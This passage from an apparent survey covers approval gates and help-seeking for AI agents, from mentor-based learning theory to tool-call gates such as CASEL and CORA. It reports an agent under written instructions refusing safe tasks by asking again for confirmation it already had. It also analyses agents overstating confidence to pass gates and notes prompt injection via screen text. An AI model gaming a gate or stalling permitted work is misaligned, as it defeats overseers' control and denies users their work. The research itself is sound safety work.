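Small risks compound quickly when payoffs are multiplied across rounds. With a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds, the agent loses just 0.001 per round but survives only 37 percent of the time. Most work in learning theory aims only for the average regret per round to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, but Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero. This is possible because the agent can choose its level of caution to suit the planned number of rounds.

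The agent never observes the payoffs. To learn anything about a new situation from an old one, it needs an assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If π is the mentor's policy and x′ is a situation similar to x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

In other words, copying what the mentor did two millimetres away can cost at most 2L, with L measured per millimetre.

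### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof constructs a world where each answer helps only in a small neighbourhood:

1. Situations are random points on a line from 0 to 1, and there are two actions.
2. The line has many equal sections. In each one, a separate coin flip decides which action is perfectly safe.
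3. The other action is slightly risky. Its risk is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the borders, so local generalization holds.

An answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each error has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with a survival chance of about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

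The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With a million sections, each error would carry so little risk that the agent would survive about 88 percent of the time.

### When questions can become rare

The construction works because the mentor's policy can switch between actions as often as the proof requires. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. Rules of the form "push if the puck is at least d centimetres from the edge" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule pushes at the nearer of two positions and holds back at the farther one. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations don't concentrate too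 heavily on a few points. A finite *Littlestone dimension* is a stricter condition, and it is enough even if an adversary picks the situations one by one.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights. Before taking the action that policy proposes, it applies a *familiarity test*. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if the distance is above a threshold.

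The proof multiplies two bounds. The weights limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the familiarity test limits the cost of each difference to L times the threshold. If n numbers describe a situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

number of mistakes ≈ T^(1/(2n+1))

cost of each mistake ≈ T^(−2/(2n+1))

total regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

The number of mistakes grows with T, but the regret from each one shrinks faster. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding about 0.0001, for a total regret of about 0.01.

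The familiarity test also can't keep triggering requests at a constant rate. When the mentor confirms the proposed action, the area around that situation becomes familiar for that action, and a bounded space fits only a limited number of such areas. When the mentor disagrees, the agent has found a mistaken proposal, and the weights limit the number of these. With n = 1, the agent makes about 100,000 requests in a million rounds, and the share of rounds with a request keeps falling as T grows.

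#### Distance in place of variance

This algorithm uses a familiarity test where other gates use a learned variance. The test measures only the agent's ignorance, so harmless randomness does not make the agent ask for help. If the mentor has often pushed from a slippery spot, the agent can push there without asking, however much the results vary.

The test also depends on the action. Suppose the threshold is 1 centimetre and the mentor has made a gentle push half a centimetre from the puck's current position. The agent can push gently without asking, but it has to ask before pushing hard if the mentor's nearest hard push was 20 centimetres away.

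An ordinary gate gets no label when it blocks an action, whereas an agent that asks for help learns what the mentor would do. The agent still doesn't find out whether the blocked action would have worked.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 result compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. This can make an agent that has already done lasting damage look better than it is. Suppose one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Once the agent has taken the bad one, all later actions are equally good, so comparing it with the mentor in that same situation shows no further shortfall.

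Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, instead start both from the same state and let each live with the consequences of its actions. They prove that the average regret per round and the rate of requests still both go to zero. The proof turns one kind of learner into another:

1. A learner that sees the right answer in every round can also manage with answers in a random sample of rounds.
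2. Adding the familiarity test makes such a learner avoid catastrophe.
3. A learner that can avoid catastrophe in every world that meets the assumptions also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last step is surprising because a robot can avoid many accidents and earn nothing by never moving. It holds because the agent here has to match the mentor whatever the payoffs measure, including the chance of reaching the states that the mentor would reach. If the agent's total regret on that measure is at most ρ, its total loss of reward over T rounds is at most (T + 1)ρ, because an agent that departs from the mentor's course can lose at most the reward of every round. When ρ goes to zero, so does the loss per round.

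*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that decides when to ask for help without measuring the distance between situations. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a large loss, a reward of −L, is possible. Long experience of good rewards makes it reluctant to try anything new, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or below. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to perform about as well as its best mentor, and that a mentor will always be first to do anything that is both unprecedented and simple to describe. But no computer can run the agent exactly, because it reasons over all computable worlds.

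### What a neural estimator lacks

The familiarity test needs a measure of distance between two situations that is small only when the same action is about equally safe in both. The 2025 paper compares having such a measure to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't exist. Distance in centimetres would need an enormous L, because the risk jumps at the table edge.

Distances between a network's internal features can be a worse signal for when to ask for help than uncertainty about the next action. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent ran past it. Versions that asked for help when they were unsure of their next action mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had already passed the coin.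 A novelty detector that used the agent's features did about as well as asking at random, and its requests had no connection with the misplaced coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained policies on the changed levels to decide when to ask for help. The policy that received the raw image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's features asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin and 13.4 percent without it. The features apparently didn't represent the coin at all, since the agent had never needed to detect it. A familiarity test based on them would therefore not have flagged the changed levels as unfamiliar.

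The other assumptions are also hard to meet:

- The mentor's policy must belong to a known, simple class, and the algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate. With a VC dimension of 10 and an accuracy of 0.01, the bound on the number of candidates is about 10³⁶. A network trained by gradient descent keeps no such list and comes with no comparable limit on its mistakes.
- The agent must see everything relevant. A camera that can't show wax on the table makes two different situations look the same.
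- The situation must have few dimensions. With n = 10, the formulas give about 720,000 requests in a million rounds and a regret of about 0.5. Getting the regret down to 0.01 would take about 10⁴² rounds.
- The mentor must follow a fixed policy and answer in time. A tired operator may give different answers to the same question, and a puck that is already sliding won't wait for one.

Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded examples, so that the agent wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions. A designer can also use the random requests, which don't depend on the network's features. They are the only requests here that can reveal a mistake the agent has no reason to suspect, though if they are infrequent, they may come too late to prevent it.

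## Gates on the tool calls of language model agents

A language model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that a program runs for it. A tool might search a mailbox, send a payment, or delete a database. A gate checks each call the model proposes before the program runs it. The rule from the puck example still applies, but its inputs are harder to estimate.

The arm made one kind of move thousands of times, whereas a tool-using agent may read a file, edit a record and send a message within a minute, and an error would do different damage at each step. Labels are scarce because collecting them would require many harmful errors, such as mistaken payments. A call can also be wrong because the user left something out. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a bonus for Sarah without saying which Sarah, how much or why.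 The confidence score that the gate uses may also be only a number the model stated in its output.

### Matching the check to the action

A gate that uses only uncertainty treats a doubtful search and a doubtful payment alike. CASEL, the gate by Zhang and colleagues, multiplies the probability p that a call is wrong by its consequence c. The consequence runs from 0 to 1 and combines a fixed severity for each tool with the size of the call, such as the amount of money. The gate then chooses the check m with the lowest value of

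J(m) = γ_m × p × c + λ × k(m) + μ × q(m)

Here γ_m is the share of errors that get past the check, k(m) is the compute it uses, and q(m) is the burden on the user. The weights λ and μ put k(m) and q(m) on the same scale as harm.

Which checks the gate can use depends on whether the call is reversible. The gate can try a reversible edit in a sandbox, where mistakes don't affect the real system, but it can't test a real payment that way. In the simulation, only irreversible calls with serious consequences could go to a person for approval. The table applies the simulation's constants, with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015, to three calls that each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong.

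| Proposed call | Consequence | Run directly | Verify first | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | not available | not available |
| Reversible edit | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | not available |
| Payment | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | not available | **0.061** |

Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 batches of 6,000 tasks, with 20 actions in each task. About 58 percent of the actions only read data, 28 percent were reversible and 14 percent were irreversible. A task counted as harmful if at least one wrong action had a consequence of 0.45 or more. All the gates in the next table used the same amount of computing.

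| Gate | Harmful tasks | Tasks without any error | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.76% | 29.48% | 0% |
| Uncertainty only | 14.75% | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Consequence only | 4.38% | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.82% | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 47.01% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.53% | 46.56% | 0% |
| CASEL, uncalibrated scores | 8.22% | 47.83% | 8.4% |

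CASEL halved the rate of harmful tasks compared with the uncertainty-only gate. A simpler gate, which ranks actions by probability times consequence and gives the riskiest ones the strongest available check, resulted in slightly less harm than CASEL but sent 45 percent more actions to a person. The main benefit of CASEL's full formula is therefore saving people's time.

The version without reversibility-aware routing did about as badly as the uncertainty-only gate. That version could only verify actions, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification misses 42 percent of errors while human approval misses 4 percent. Even verifying every action left 15.47 percent of tasks harmful. The comparison therefore measures the value of stronger checks at least as much as the value of knowing which actions are irreversible.

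Removing calibration added only 1.2 points, but this may understate its importance because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the cost weights of each version until it used the same amount of computing, which can make up for scores on the wrong scale. When they halved all the predicted probabilities, the rate rose to 16.6 percent, apparently because the gate then ran fewer checks. A designer who can't retune the weights after every change to the estimator still needs calibrated scores.

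Giving each task a total risk budget raised the rate of harmful tasks to 11.82 percent, because once the budget ran out, the gate used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task.

None of these rates predicts what would happen with a real agent. Zhang and colleagues assumed how effective each check was instead of measuring it, and halving those values raised CASEL's rate to 21 percent. A reviewer who approves requests without reading them could easily be only half as effective as they assumed.

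Verification and sandboxing can't supply information that only the user has. In a further simulation, one action in ten lacked such information, and 18.5 percent of tasks were still harmful with CASEL. Adding a signal for ambiguity that prompted a question to the user reduced the rate to 8.4 percent.

### When a check is worth making

The right decision can change with the consequences of an action, even when the agent has the same information. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stored a customer's address sixty days ago. The agent can send printed documents there without asking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

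Suppose the address has a 10 percent chance of being out of date, and declining to ship costs 1. A check costs 0.1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. If a parcel sent to the wrong address loses θ, the expected costs are

ship: 0.1θ

check, then ship only if the address is confirmed: 0.28 + 0.01θ

decline: 1

The agent should ship immediately if θ is below about 3.1, and check the address first if θ is between 3.1 and 72. Above 72 it should decline without checking, because a confirmed address would still be wrong 1.2 percent of the time. A gate that scores only the reliability of the stored address can't distinguish these three cases.

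Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of everyday tools. The gate spent 34 percent less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs, and it let through 44 percent of actions, compared with 39 percent for the fixed policy. By their measure of the gate's errors, neither policy let through a harmful action. In a second environment, a simplified version of the gate saved 21 percent on checks but blocked a few more safe actions.

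### Tests on phone apps

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on an agent that operates phone apps by tapping and typing. One model scores the risk of each proposed tap. If the score is above the threshold, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or abort. Both models use the user's original goal and treat text on the screen only as evidence, because a malicious message could contain instructions.

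Their benchmark has 150 harmless tasks and 150 harmful ones, such as those involving unwanted payments or permissions. The table gives results on the harmful tasks, in percent. The F1 score combines the share of interventions that were justified with the share of necessary interventions that took place.

| Agent | Harm rate | Tasks handled correctly | Intervention F1 | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
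| AutoGLM, no gate | 3.58 | 44.44 | 39.56 | 1.58 |
| AutoGLM, general model as critic | 4.30 | 46.46 | 44.21 | 3.85 |
| AutoGLM, fixed rules | 24.37 | 47.47 | 55.93 | 46.15 |
| CORA | 4.37 | 79.80 | 85.29 | 19.23 |

CORA was much better at recognising when to intervene, but its harm rate was no lower than that of AutoGLM without a gate. The harm rates are hard to interpret, because fixed rules that can only stop actions shouldn't make an agent seven times as harmful. The measure probably depends on how far each run got or how many steps it took.

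On the harmless tasks, CORA intervened needlessly only 0.42 percent of the time. On MobileRisk, a benchmark from another group, it caught 76 percent of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54 percent of the safe ones. In a test of 20 ordinary phone tasks, CORA completed 8 and AutoGLM completed 6, a difference too small to show that the gate helps.

One ablation supports scoring actions rather than screens. Without the proposed tap as an input, the risk model couldn't distinguish "Cancel" from "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen, and the gate performed worse at every threshold.

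### Written instructions or a gate outside the model

Instead of adding a gate, a designer could instruct the model to ask before doing anything irreversible. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared this approach with a check that runs outside the model, just before each tool call. The check confirms that all required fields are present, looks up the current state of the system, and has a separate model judge whether the user authorised the action.

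Seven models attempted 120 simulated hazardous tasks, where the agent should pause, and 24 safe tasks, where it had everything it needed. Each cell gives the percentage of hazardous tasks where the agent paused, then the percentage of safe tasks it completed.

| Model | No policy | Written instructions | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
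| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |

With written instructions, GPT-4o completed just one of the 24 safe tasks and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both measures with the same instructions, so designers have to test how each model responds to them. The outside check gave similar results for all the models. It also runs no matter what text the agent reads or writes, although the model that judges authorisation could still make mistakes.

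Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a global setting that requires confirmation before system-level actions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this too coarse. They want the agent to name the specific action and its effects when it asks for confirmation, and to ask before making any binding commitment, even one that doesn't involve running code or opening a web page.

### When stated belief and action come apart

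A gate could also ask the model how confident it is. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) gives a reason to check the model's decisions as well as its answers. Twelve models received a client's question about whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. They could give a probability, search the web or decline to predict.

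The models gave a prediction 6.5 percent of the time with no data and 54 percent of the time with a full panel of real market indicators. Their stated probabilities hardly changed, going from an average of 4.7 points away from 50 percent to 7.7 points away.

In a separate experiment, Aggarwal replaced every number on the panel with one from a different date. The models made predictions 36.8 percent of the time with the false panel, 37.6 percent with the real one, and 24.5 percent with a shorter display. Four models never made a prediction in this experiment, three nearly always did, and most of the increase over the shorter display came from three Claude models.

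These results are weaker evidence of reckless action than they appear. Giving a client a probability of 53 percent is a mild act, and counting only predictions at least 15 points from 50 percent lowers the rate with the full panel from 54 to 7.5 percent. The tasks were also forecasts, with no payments or deletions. Still, the results show that new information can change what a model does without much changing the confidence it reports, so an audit of stated probabilities could miss the change.

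The models could often recognise the problem when asked directly. When told to decide first whether the question was answerable, they made predictions only 10.2 percent of the time. An instruction of the same length to be thorough left the rate at 47.6 percent. In a test with six open-weight models, a threshold on their claimed advantage over guessing separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 83.7 percent accuracy, compared with 67.9 percent for the models' own decisions. Aggarwal chose the threshold that worked best on those questions, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones, but the result somewhat supports letting a separate rule make the decision.

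Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model then declined all the original share-price questions. The training failed when the required answer format left no room for reasoning, and in one such test a variant of the model answered all 48 unanswerable questions.

Some probabilities inside an agent do not measure confidence in the outcome. In Paul (2026), *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, a controller chose among 729 ways of setting up a task. The average probability of its choice was 0.0014, roughly 1 in 729, but the tasks succeeded about 60 percent of the time. A gate that triggered a request for help whenever this probability was low would trigger one every time.

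### Training an agent to predict its own success

An untrained model's stated confidence may contain little information, especially at the start of a task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a model with 7 billion parameters for its chance of success on 64 simulated household tasks. After choosing its first action, it answered 50 percent every time.

Hathidara then trained the model to state a confidence c at every step and rewarded it according to how the attempt ended. With Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for accuracy is

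1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p and the model's stated confidence is c, the average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c equals p. The model made six attempts at each task, and training reinforced the steps that scored above the average of those attempts on outcome and on the accuracy of their stated confidence.

Four versions of this reward cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the success rate. Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. Successful attempts accounted for 5.7 percent of steps, so a model that always predicted a 5.7 percent chance of success would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained models scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

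The ranking also improved. In the first three steps, the chance that a step from a successful attempt scored higher than one from a failed attempt rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of those steps, the success rate rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

This improvement came from the models becoming better at recognising which tasks they would fail, not at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second text-based environment, the trained model did get better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones early in the attempt. A score that mostly reflects the difficulty of the task can help an operator choose which tasks to hand to a person, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular payment should go through.

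A score trained to predict task success also doesn't measure safety, because an agent may fail without doing any damage or succeed after deleting a file that someone needed. A gate on irreversible actions would need a score trained to predict harm instead.

### Why an agent may overstate its confidence

Hathidara's model earned nothing for getting a gate's approval. If a designer trains an agent with a gate in place and rewards completed tasks, the agent can earn more by reporting a confidence high enough to pass. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, write its payoff for reporting r, when the true chance of success is p, as

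V(r) = −w_C (r − p)² + w_A R q(r)

The first term penalises inaccurate reports. In the second, q(r) is the chance of approval and R is the reward for the task. The weights w_C and w_A set how much accuracy and approval matter.

With a sharp threshold t, an honest agent below t gets no approval. Raising its report to exactly t pays if

w_A R > w_C (t − p)²

For example, a risk limit of 2.4 percent means t is 0.976. If w_A R is a tenth of w_C, any agent with a true chance between about 66 and 97.6 percent gains by claiming 97.6 percent. A smoother approval rule leads to smaller overstatements, but over a wider range of cases.

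#### What the theorem proves

The trilemma concerns three goals: always choosing the most useful action, always reporting the true chance of success, and always getting approval. Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't achieve all three if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold. An agent that chooses such an action and reports honestly has to report a number below the threshold, so the gate won't reliably approve the action. If the threshold is sharp and a safer action is always available, the agent can achieve any two of the three goals.

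This part follows almost directly from the definitions, since a gate that approved everything would be pointless. The incentive to overstate is the more useful result. It assumes that the agent's behaviour reflects its true chance of success, that the approver can't see that chance, and that training finds the report with the highest payoff. Lovén and colleagues prove that for certain symmetric kinds of random variation in the reports, a training step that starts from honest reporting raises the average report. With other kinds of variation, the average can stay the same or fall.

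The theorem also requires a report to be accurate in each case, because an agent can be calibrated on average while giving every action the same score. If half of its actions have a 99 percent chance of success and the other half 85 percent, it can report 92 percent for all of them, so the riskier half also passes a 90 percent threshold.

A designer who knows the weights can raise the threshold to allow for overstatement. To approve only actions with a true chance of at least p_min, the threshold should be

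t = p_min + √(w_A R / w_C)

This works only if t is at most 1. When p_min is 0.976, w_A R must be less than 0.06 percent of w_C, so the correction is of little use for gates on rare, serious harm. It also assumes that every task has the same reward.

Detecting overstatement from outcomes is slow. Lovén and colleagues give a bound under which about 2,400 outcomes are enough to detect an overstatement of 5 points with at most a 5 percent chance of either a false alarm or a miss.

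Their experiment is less informative than the proofs. A language model generated up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions, and a program picked the one with the highest payoff, using the probabilities of the generated words as the confidence report. With a large bonus for passing the threshold, the Brier score of the chosen answers was 41 percent worse than with no bonus, and two other models showed the same pattern. This is expected, because a program that picks the highest payoff will favor high reports when they earn a bonus. The experiment didn't test whether a model learns to overstate its confidence during training.

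#### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to make the agent hand over every task below the threshold to a competent person or a stronger system. This keeps the benefit of those tasks, but something has to enforce the rule, because the agent would still gain by overstating. Lovén and colleagues assume such enforcement but don't show how to build it.

The other remedy is to train a separate critic, only for accuracy, to report the confidence. Its training doesn't reward approval, so it doesn't encourage overstated confidence. Most of the learned gates for robots already work this way, as does CORA's risk model. However, the agent can still find actions whose risk the critic underestimates, and the critic needs as much information about the chance of success as the agent has. Small errors matter most near the threshold. If the critic's typical error doubles, its average squared error quadruples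 but may still look negligible, while the number of actions it wrongly lets through roughly doubles.
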